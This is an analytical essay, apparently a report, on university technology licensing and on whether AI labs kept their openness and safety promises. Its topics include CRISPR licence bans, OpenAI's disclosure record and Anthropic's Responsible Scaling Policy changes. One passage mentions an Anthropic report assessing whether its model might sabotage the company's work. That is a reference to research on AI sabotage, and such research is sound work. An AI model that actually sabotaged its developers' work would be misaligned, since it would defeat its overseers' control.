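American researchers usually agree to assign their inventions to a university when it hires them. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an invention belongs first to its inventor, even if federal money paid for the work, and that the Bayh-Dole Act does not automatically transfer it to the university. A Stanford researcher had agreed to assign future inventions to the university, but then visited a company and signed a form that immediately assigned them to that company. Roche later bought the company's rights, and Stanford could not sue Roche for using the resulting HIV test.

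Once the university owns a patent, it looks for a licensee. According to *In The Public Interest* (Contreras, 2023), the licensee is often an established company, but researchers may form their own company when the field is too new to have established ones. In 2020, start-ups received about 16 per cent of the licences and options that American universities granted.

A new company has little cash, so the university often takes shares as part of the price. A 2023 review for the British government recommended a stake of 10 to 25 per cent in life-science spinouts and 10 per cent or less in software ones. Stanford took shares in Google in return for the patent on its search method, and sold them for $336 million. A small stake seldom gives a university control, and it can make the university less willing to enforce restrictions on how the company uses the research. If the university owns 10 per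 cent of a spinout and waives a use restriction that was lowering the company's value by $50 million, the university's shares gain $5 million.

The licence is mostly about getting a product to market. Editas Medicine's *Form 8-K* reproduces a December 2016 licence covering a gene-cutting enzyme called Cpf1. The Broad Institute, a research centre with close ties to Harvard and MIT, signed on behalf of several universities that owned the patents. The contract sets development milestones and royalties, and has sections on reserved rights, manufacturing in the United States, sublicences, termination and successors. Licences like this do not normally require a company to publish its research.

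Universities have less to bargain with in AI. If a laboratory has already released its code under an open-source licence, the company's founders can use it on the same terms as anyone else. The university may then have no patent or trade secret to license, and so no contract in which to set conditions.

### The Nine Points

A commercial licence can also restrict academics who had nothing to do with the deal. In 1998, researchers at the University of Wisconsin produced the first long-lasting line of human embryonic stem cells. The university's patent foundation, WARF, later charged other academics $5,000 for the cells and limited their freedom to share them with collaborators. WARF's former managing director told Contreras that the limits on distribution came from exclusive licences it had signed with the biotechnology company Geron. WARF cut the price to $500 in 2006 at NIH's urging.

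Partly in response to such disputes, eleven American universities and the Association of American Medical Colleges published the "Nine Points" in March 2007. Stanford News Service's *Major universities offer guidelines for responsible technology licensing* (2007) presented them as a way to protect the public interest when universities license their discoveries. The points advise universities to reserve research rights for all non-profit and government bodies, share research tools widely, think carefully before suing, and consider the needs of poor patients. The document includes suggested wording for many of these terms, but no one is obliged to use it. By September 2021, the document had 118 signatories.

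Contreras checked whether the wording appeared in actual contracts. He examined 220 university licences signed between 1991 and 2018, 118 of which predated the Nine Points.

| Term in the licence | Before March 2007 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves research rights for the university alone | 47% | 25% |
| Reserves research rights for all non-profits | 43% | 73% |
| Allows transfer of materials to non-profit laboratories | 40% | 44% |
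| Ensures cheap or free medicines for the poor | 0% | 0% |

The Nine Points may not explain all of the large increase in research rights for all non-profits. The share rose by 31 percentage points among universities that signed, from 48 to 79 per cent, and by 25 points among those that did not, from 40 to 65 per cent. Contreras thinks the document changed habits across the whole profession. Universities may also have wanted more protection from patent suits after *Madey v. Duke*.

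The terms that spread cost the companies little. Letting academics use a patented method in the laboratory loses the licensee few sales, whereas a duty to supply cheap medicines could lose it many. Only 3 per cent of the licences required the company to consult the university or get its permission before suing over the patent, and the other 97 per cent required only notice. In 2020, too late for the study to cover, UCLA announced that it would require a plan for affordable access in all its biomedical licences.

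Most of the contracts came from companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and 83 per cent concerned biomedicine. They provide very little evidence about how universities license AI.

### The Broad Institute's bans

The Broad has gone further than most licensors by banning some uses of CRISPR, a method of editing genes. *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) describes two of its licences. Editas, which has rights to use the method in human medicine, agreed not to modify human embryos or germ cells (those that become eggs and sperm), and not to modify animal cells to produce organs for transplant into people. In 2016, the agricultural company Monsanto agreed not to make gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a whole population, or sterile seeds, which farmers would have to buy again every year. It also agreed not to do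 research aimed at selling tobacco products.

In *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, Issi Rozen, the Broad's chief business officer, explained the reasons for the farming bans and the exceptions to them. For example, scientists may still edit tobacco plants for basic research or to manufacture medicines. The bans probably cost the Broad little. Rozen noted that no company had marketed sterile seeds in the thirty years since the idea first appeared. A gene drive spreads by itself, so repeat sales would be difficult. A ban on a more lucrative use would be harder to keep because, as Guerrini and colleagues point out, licensees generally pay less when they accept such limits.

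The bans have survived later deals. The Broad and the seed company Corteva kept all three when they began jointly licensing their farming patents, according to the Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture*. A joint scheme with the laboratory supplier MilliporeSigma also excludes clinical editing of the human germline, SynBioBeta reports.

Little is known about enforcement. Guerrini and colleagues argue that the Broad could take a licensee to court or write penalties into its licences, but they give no example of a licensor doing either. There seems to be no public record of the Broad suing anyone over these bans. Its licensees may obey them, they may never have wanted to do what the bans prohibit, or nobody may have checked whether they comply.

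The Broad can sue anyone who uses CRISPR without permission for infringement, but only in countries where it holds a patent, and only until the patent expires. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. A Chinese court imprisoned him for practising medicine illegally, a charge unrelated to patent terms.

Another of the Broad's conditions is more likely to be used. Companies developing human treatments usually want exclusive rights, which could let them block work on genes they are not studying. Broad Institute's *Licensing gene editing systems* describes its answer, "inclusive innovation", which limits the main licensee's exclusivity after an initial period. Under the Cpf1 contract, another company can propose a treatment aimed at a particular gene. Editas must then show by a deadline that it, or a partner, has a credible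 plan and has started work on that gene. If it cannot, the Broad can license the other company. A rival that wants the licence has a commercial reason to hold Editas to this condition, but nobody would make money by enforcing the ban on gene drives.

### Do founders stop publishing?

Life scientists seem to publish somewhat less after they join a firm. In *Commercializing Science*, Toole and Czarnitzki (2010) studied scientists with NIH research grants who later started or joined companies. They identified these scientists through a federal programme for small businesses, which requires a project's lead scientist to work mainly for the business. *Life Scientist Mobility from Academe to Industry*, the 2007 working-paper version, compares 89 of them with 444 randomly chosen scientists who also had NIH grants.

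While still in academia, the future entrepreneurs published about 26 per cent more papers a year than their peers. After they joined a firm, their output fell by about 17 per cent, from roughly 2.2 papers a year to 1.9. Comparing scientists with their own earlier records accounts for lasting differences in talent, but it does not prove that the firm caused the decline, since some scientists may leave when their research is already slowing.

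Toole and Czarnitzki also estimated the total loss to American universities between 1994 and 2004 at the equivalent of 86 per cent of the papers MIT published in those years. This estimate is much less reliable, because they assumed that every university spinout took one scientist away for good and that all fields behave like the life sciences. They call it speculative themselves.

Many founders do not leave academia for good. In a 2009 follow-up, summarized by the German research institute ZEW, founders who returned to academia or never fully left it published as much as their peers, though less than they once had. By contrast, Zucker and Darby found that "star" biomedical scientists published more when they worked with firms, according to SSTI, an American organization that promotes regional innovation.

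AI researchers change their habits far more sharply. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links publication records to US employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. It compares academics who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 with academics who moved to another university, so both groups had changed jobs. The table shows the difference between the two groups three years after the move, adjusted for any difference the year before.

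| Outcome | Move to industry, relative to a move within academia |
|---|---|
| Papers per year | About 65% fewer |
| Chance of publishing any paper in a year | 30 percentage points lower |
| Patents per year | 530% more |
| Chance of obtaining any patent in a year | 6 percentage points higher |
| Earnings | 63% higher |

The two groups had followed similar paths before the moves, which makes the comparison more convincing. The rise in patents looks very large partly because academics obtain so few. The results also apply more to employees than to founders, since young researchers increasingly moved to large, old companies. The last moves in the sample took place in 2018, before AI companies sold chatbots.

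*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers ten years in with average citations.

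A researcher who publishes less has not necessarily broken a promise, so finding out what happened to the promises requires following particular groups.

### Four AI groups

| Group | Early promise or practice | Route | What changed | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code, weights and predictions | Sister company, Isomorphic Labs | AlphaFold 3 came out without its code | Academics can get AlphaFold 3; companies cannot use it freely |
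| Meta's protein team | Open release of its ESM models | Start-up, then a philanthropic institute | The start-up kept its largest model private | The team works for a non-profit; the older models remain open |
| Chatbot Arena | Open code, shared data, neutral rankings | Venture-funded company | It sells services to the companies it ranks | The public rankings are still free, and it has continued to release some data |
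| DeepMind Health | Separation of patient data from Google; an outside review panel | Absorption by Google | Google took over the contracts and the panel closed | Google has withdrawn the app |

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, became more open just as commercialization began. DeepMind released the code in July 2021 and at first barred commercial use of the weights. It lifted that ban in January 2022, two months after its parent company, Alphabet, announced Isomorphic Labs, a company that would design drugs with AI.

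AlphaFold 3 was worth more to a drug company than its predecessor because it also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. In January 2024, Isomorphic signed deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis that paid $82.5 million up front. In May, DeepMind and Isomorphic published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without the code. Scientists could use it only through a website, for non-commercial work and with a daily limit.

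DeepMind had not promised to release AlphaFold 3, and AlphaFold 2's licence did not cover later models. *Nature* had a rule that authors should make such code available, but its editors made an exception, so the paper was published without the code. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. DeepMind then said it would release the code for academic use within six months, and did so in November 2024, roughly on time. Academics have to apply for the weights and may not use them commercially.

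Competitors restored much of what companies had lost. Also in November 2024, researchers at MIT released a similar model, Boltz-1, under a licence that allows commercial use. Isomorphic has kept its later work more private. In February 2026, it described a new drug-design system without releasing its code or weights.

Meta's researchers released ESM-2, a family of protein models, under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. Meta disbanded the group in 2023, and several members founded EvolutionaryScale, which announced $142 million in funding in 2024. The start-up released the smallest version of the next model, ESM3, for non-commercial use and offered the larger versions only as a paid service.

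Nobody broke a licence, because Meta's terms covered the models it had released and nothing required its former employees to share their next ones. Those terms also meant that Meta could not take ESM-2 back from people who already had it, even if it closed the team.

In November 2025 the EvolutionaryScale team joined Biohub, a non-profit research institute funded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Biohub has no investors to repay and says it wants to share its tools with other scientists, so the team has less reason to withhold its models. But whether it releases them will depend on Biohub's policy and donors, and the move does not by itself change the licence on ESM3.

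Students and researchers at Berkeley launched the website **Chatbot Arena** in 2023. Users compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the chatbots by these votes. The group promised to keep its platform open-source and to share data periodically. In April 2025 it announced that it was forming a company and promised to keep the rankings neutral. A month later it raised $100 million in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. The company has since begun selling evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason to please the companies it ranks.

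The most serious complaint, though, concerns a practice that began before the company existed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score can climb the rankings partly by luck. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the rankings. The Arena team disputed the findings and pointed out that its policy had openly allowed tests of unreleased models since March 2024. The neutrality promise was incomplete from the start, because the rules did not require developers to disclose every version they tested.

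The company has kept some of its openness. In July 2025, for example, it released about 140,000 conversations with users' votes. Anyone can still copy the original code, but a copy would have no voters, and the site's value comes from its users' votes.

**DeepMind Health.** In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, began giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients for Streams, an app that warns doctors of kidney injury. After criticism, DeepMind promised never to link patient data with Google accounts, products or services. It also appointed a panel of outsiders to review its health work and publish their findings.

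The law already restricted how patient records could be shared, but the regulator enforced it late and lightly. In July 2017 Britain's data-protection regulator found that the Royal Free had broken the law when it shared the records. The regulator required the trust to change its practices but did not fine it. Courts have also rejected a claim on behalf of all 1.6 million patients, most recently in December 2024.

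In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. Critics saw this as a broken promise. DeepMind replied that the hospitals would still control the data, and there is no public evidence that Google linked the records to its users' accounts. DeepMind probably kept the promise as worded, though patients who took it to mean that Google would stay out of their care had reason to feel misled.

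The review panel ended with the transfer. DeepMind said that a panel designed for a British company was unlikely to suit a global one. DeepMind had reportedly secured a ban on military use when Google bought it in 2014, but no similar agreement protected the panel. The panel could publish criticism but could not block the transfer or insist on continuing.

The hospitals were in a stronger position because Google needed new contracts with them. Five trusts signed and a sixth, Yeovil, did not. The five could have asked Google to keep the panel as a condition of signing.

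## Have AI labs stayed as open as they began?

AI labs have mostly become less open. OpenAI and Google DeepMind share much less about their best models than they once did. Meta released the weights of its leading models for three years but now keeps its strongest one private. OpenAI warned early on that it might publish less for safety reasons, so publishing less did not in itself break its word. But much of what it later withheld would help competitors more than criminals, and it did not give competition as a reason for secrecy in its early public statements.

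A lab can make four things public. Papers explain how a method works, and code lets others run or repeat the work. Weights let anyone use and alter a model without asking permission. Facts about training and testing, such as where the data came from and how often the model fails, let outsiders judge the model even if they cannot run it. Many "open" models come with weights but almost no information about the training data.

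### What OpenAI said it would share

OpenAI's founding documents gave it wide discretion over how open to be. Its certificate of incorporation, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator, said OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", but did not explain when that would be.

OpenAI was more definite in its 2016 application for tax-exempt status, where it wrote that it would regularly release its results and share its software under open-source licences, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also said it did not plan to help develop commercial products. A lawyer quoted in the article thought the later change of plan was acceptable because a charity can change course if it reports this on its annual tax returns, as OpenAI had.

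*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that the founders were more guarded in private. In June 2015, Altman expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In January 2016, a correspondent warned Elon Musk, one of the founders, that giving away AI research could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from the results, he wrote, and "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered, "Yup."

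When Musk later sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange to show that he had understood the plan, but ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment. The email is a good answer to Musk, but a weaker one to researchers who joined because of the public statements and never saw it. The remark about recruitment fits the theory of time inconsistency, since openness helps a lab most while it is hiring its first staff.

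OpenAI told the public that its openness had limits. In March 2016, its co-founder Greg Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* saying that the lab would give away its research in the short term but might not immediately share a dangerous technology. On an early "About" page, from when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI wrote, "We will not keep information private for private benefit", but said it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

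OpenAI's 2018 Charter repeated the warning. In it, OpenAI said that it published most of its research "today", but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

Together, these statements amount to a conditional promise that OpenAI could keep while withholding dangerous work. Withholding work to protect its sales is much harder to reconcile with the "About" page, though OpenAI could argue that its sales fund its mission and so are not a purely private benefit.

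### What OpenAI released

GPT-2, a model that writes text, was the first major test of the safety exception. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper and a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. It withheld the larger versions because people might use them to produce fake news or impersonate others. It then released them in stages, ending with the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy, trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

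GPT-3 followed in 2020. OpenAI described the model in a long paper but sold access to it through an online service instead of releasing the weights. A few months later, it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model. OpenAI said it sold access because the revenue would pay for research and few organizations could run such a large model themselves. Its third reason, the only one about danger, was that it could cut off customers who misused the model.

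OpenAI stopped disclosing even basic facts about training when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report withheld the model's size and design, the computing power used and how OpenAI had assembled the data. The report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to favour open-sourcing its work.

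| Model | Paper | Code | Weights | Facts about training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Yes | To run the model, not to train it | Yes, over nine months | Size, design and test results; a description of the data, but not the data |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Yes | No | No | Size, design, main data sources and test results |
| GPT-4 (2023) | A technical report | No | No | Test results, but almost nothing about training |
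| gpt-oss (2025) | A model card | To run the models | Yes | Size, design and safety tests, but not the data |

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models, the first language models it had opened this way since GPT-2. Earlier that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek had given away a strong reasoning model, and Altman had written on Reddit that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. OpenAI continued to sell access to its best models and kept their weights private.

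*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five principles for OpenAI, none of which is a promise to publish research. The first commits the company to resisting the concentration of power, partly by giving everyone access to AI. In the terms used earlier, OpenAI has *replaced* a promise to share research with a promise to share access to its products. Altman also wrote that the worry about GPT-2 had been "misplaced", but that the company had learned from it to release its technology gradually. He promised to be open about when and why the principles change, which would at least make a future retreat easier to spot.

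### Google DeepMind's publication controls

DeepMind built its reputation by publishing its research, and its papers on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and on AlphaFold are among the best known in the field. Publishing was more a usual practice than something DeepMind had promised to do, so it is harder to say that the company has broken a commitment.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). The report said the aim was to stop competitors benefiting from DeepMind's research, and that it had become harder to publish work that revealed valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was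 updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

A six-month embargo is not long by the standards of biology, where about a fifth of the life scientists surveyed in the 1990s had delayed publishing a result for longer. But AI moves faster, so a method may be out of date by the time the embargo ends.

Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, gave the same reason on the record. In an interview for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), he said there was "so much commercial pressure" that labs could not share some things as openly as before, which he called a shame but understandable. He also thought it might be good if AI progressed more slowly, but he did not present that as the purpose of the secrecy.

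DeepMind may have lost some staff because of the controls. Nolan reports an analysis by the data company Zeki, which found that DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. In 2023 the lab hired about twelve such people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Zeki's founder points out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

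The departures from DeepMind also coincided with very large pay offers from rivals and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, a quarter went to Anthropic and 14 per cent to OpenAI, both of which publish far fewer papers than DeepMind. So most of them probably did not leave for the freedom to publish, though some of those who started their own companies may have wanted more control over their research.

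### Meta's licences

Meta became more open when it first moved from research to business. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, under a licence that banned commercial use. Someone posted a copy online within days. In July Meta released Llama 2 for both research and commercial use.

The new licence still protected Meta from its largest competitors. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed separate permission, and nobody could use the model's output to improve a rival language model. In 2024 Meta began to allow such use of the output if the new model's name began with "Llama". But in 2025 it did not allow developers based in the EU to use Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, has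 never accepted that these licences meet it.

Mark Zuckerberg explained in 2024 that Meta could afford to release its models' weights because it did not make its money by selling access to them. He had also said that Meta would stop releasing weights if a model's abilities made it irresponsible to do so, an exception for danger like the one OpenAI had made.

In April 2026 Meta launched its Muse Spark model without releasing the weights. It used the model mainly in its own products and offered a private preview only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) called this access more restrictive than the paid services of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions.

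Meta did so within months, starting with a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, which it released in August under the Apache 2.0 licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). That licence has none of Llama's restrictions on large companies or rival models. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters (individual weights), making it small enough to run on a home computer. Meta trained it partly to imitate Muse Spark.

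In September, Meta would not say whether it would open its latest model, Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 15 October it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and is much larger than Glimmer (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*). Meta had given the model extra safety training and said it met the thresholds in the company's internal risk framework (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, cited security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

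Meta's policy in late 2026 is therefore to release some strong models and keep its best ones private. Its reasons for releasing any are partly commercial. In August, Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to have a political argument for government support. Constantin points out that the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models excludes the most capable ones, so avoiding regulation is a less likely motive for releasing those.

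### Labs with reasons to stay open

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released its first OLMo language model in February 2024. It published the model's training data, code and weights, along with copies of the model saved at different stages of training. It did much the same for Olmo 3 in November 2025.

Ai2 does not depend on selling a chatbot, so it loses little when others copy its work. Its funders also want openness. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to an Ai2-led project to build open models for scientists. Nvidia benefits when more people run their own models, because many of them need its chips. But Ai2's models have been much smaller than those of the leading labs, so it has not had to decide whether to give away one of the world's most powerful models.

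Several Chinese companies have released much stronger models. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open and a model from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. These companies do sell products, so it is less obvious why they give so much away.

In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained the company's openness by saying that secrecy gives only a temporary lead when a technology is changing quickly, and that the company's lasting advantage was its staff's knowledge. Openness also helped to attract staff, as Sutskever had argued in 2016. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so at first it did not need revenue from its models to survive. Open weights may also appeal to foreign customers who would not send their data to a service in China.

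Chinese developers' openness has limits too. DeepSeek has published detailed papers and model weights but not its training data, and in 2025 Alibaba kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed while giving away smaller ones. A Chinese developer that took the lead might have as much reason as OpenAI did to keep its models closed.

### Measuring the change

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores each developer out of 100 on what it discloses about its main model. The questions cover the data, labour and computing power used to build the model, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it.

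| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest score | How the researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | They searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (the BigCode project) | Developers submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 (IBM) | Some developers submitted reports; the researchers searched for the rest |

Changes in method explain part of the sharp rise and later collapse in average transparency scores. In 2024, developers could get credit for new facts they disclosed in their reports. The 2025 edition added questions, including some about how companies acquire data and monitor their models after release, and it scored some secretive companies for the first time. xAI and Midjourney came last, with 14 points each.

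Comparing each company's scores across editions removes the effect of newly added companies, but not of the new questions. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's score fell from 49 to 35 and Meta's from 60 to 31. Meta was still releasing weights at the time, which shows that a company can release a model while revealing little about it. IBM's score suggests that a business could answer the new questions. IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may want to know where a model's training data came from before they rely on it.

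Counts of published papers suggest the same, though less clearly. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. With credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions, Google and DeepMind together had 969 papers, Microsoft 369, Meta and OpenAI 64 each, and Anthropic 62.

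The study found some evidence that publishing fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The decline came before the press reported the new controls, but the controls may already have been in force. Because the decline was broad, part of it may come from gaps in the database or a change in what researchers were writing about. The counts also probably miss some of Meta's work, because the study did not collect papers from Meta's website. A count also cannot show whether a lab is holding back its most important results, since one missing paper on how to train a leading model may matter more than fifty on minor topics.

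### Danger or competition?

One way to separate the two explanations is to ask who could use the withheld information. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| What a lab withholds | Use to someone planning harm | Use to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a powerful model | High, because they can remove its safeguards | High |
| Training methods | Low, unless they have a great deal of computing power | High |
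| Model size and computing power used | Very low | Moderate |
| Sources of training data | Usually low | Moderate |
| Tests that expose a model's weaknesses | Sometimes high | Moderate |

Danger is a reasonable explanation for withholding a powerful model's weights, although outsiders cannot tell whether it is the main one. It is a poor explanation for most of what the GPT-4 report left out. Knowing how many parameters a model has gives almost no help to someone writing a computer virus, but a rival can use that number to plan its own model. Authors and photographers considering lawsuits can also use information about data sources, so fear of being sued may be a third reason for secrecy.

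DeepMind's controls are harder to classify. A paper that describes a flaw in a chatbot could help attackers, and a delay would give the company time to fix it. But according to the Financial Times report, DeepMind was also restricting papers about techniques that make its models better, and a company worried only about attackers would have no reason to delay those.

The subjects that companies publish on give some support to each explanation. Strauss and colleagues classed 16 per cent of the companies' papers as safety and reliability research, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'. This fits the Charter's prediction that sharing safety work would become more important. But the companies published much less about harm from products already in use. The universities published 2.3 times as many papers as the companies overall, but they had 53 papers on misinformation and similar abuses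 to the companies' 8, and 53 on medical uses to the companies' 9. Research on these subjects could embarrass a company or be used against it in court, and most of it would not be dangerous to publish. Companies may also have assigned fewer people to work on them.

Timing is another clue to why a lab withholds a model. If the reason is danger, the lab should be willing to release the model once the danger has passed or others have made secrecy pointless. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, which it was not selling. By 2022 it was selling GPT-3, and it kept that model's weights private when Meta and BigScience, an international research project, each shared the weights of a model of about the same size.

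The best defense of the labs is that competition is itself dangerous, so publishing a finding can be dangerous simply because it helps a competitor. If a lab publishes a better training method, its rivals catch up, and everyone has less time to make the next models safe. The Charter similarly warned of a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

The argument may be right, but it would justify keeping almost anything secret and is especially convenient for the leading lab. A lab that accepts the argument could still share confidential training details with a regulator or an independent evaluator, since neither would use them to build a rival model.

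## Have AI labs kept their safety promises?

AI labs have mostly kept their promises to write safety policies, test their models and add protections they had the resources for. They have a worse record on promises that could delay a product or divert resources from it. Anthropic withdrew its rule to pause when safeguards fell behind, and OpenAI reportedly never gave its main long-term safety team the computing power it had promised.

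A lab can break a safety promise, rewrite it, or word it so loosely that nothing would count as a breach. Outsiders can spot rewriting by comparing versions, and loose wording by reading closely. A breach is often harder to prove because the evidence is inside the company.

### Anthropic's rule to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. It defined levels of capability and, for each, a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). For example, ASL-3 safeguards should stop criminal gangs from stealing a model's weights and people with basic scientific training from using the model to make biological weapons. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the research group GovAI, the central rule was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards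 in place before its models reached the next level.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. Anthropic could first use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until it could protect the weights. Anthropic predicted that withdrawal or deletion would "rarely be necessary".

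The rule always had an exception, which Anthropic widened over time. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. Version 2.2 had this exception in a footnote near the end, while the opening summary described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

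### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal of the model, deletion of weights or a pause in training | No general duty to pause; a duty to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
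| Tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability | Anthropic acts as though the model has it | The threshold for automated AI research applies once Anthropic determines that a model has reached it |
| A model can do an entry-level AI researcher's job | Anthropic must make a case that it has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels | No such threshold |
| AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Protection against theft by states, at a minimum | Company plans for security research, monitoring and testing; protection against states is a recommendation to the industry |
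| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them |
| Public reporting | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when it deploys a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |
| Outside review | A yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The same check, plus expert review of some Risk Reports |
| Changing the policy | The board decides, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same |

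The changes in the second and third rows may matter as much as the loss of the pause. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but said that possibility was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Under version 2.2, if the company could not rule it out, it would have had to act as if the model had crossed the threshold, but version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks after this assessment.

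The evidence on automated research was thin by then. The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's first Risk Report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Claude did so well on most of the relevant tests that they were no longer informative, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. In its defence, the company had already published a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which partly overlapped with the case that version 2.2 would have required.

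### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

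Suppose that Anthropic has a highly capable model, one rival is two months behind with good safeguards, and another is three months behind with poor ones. Neither duty applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and one rival has poor safeguards. A pause here would also set Anthropic back the most, because both rivals could overtake it. Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead and whether its rivals are safe.

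Anthropic's promise in the policy is weaker for safeguards that a competitor has shown to be better and that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost. The company will make "a significant effort" to match them, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

### Was it a broken promise?

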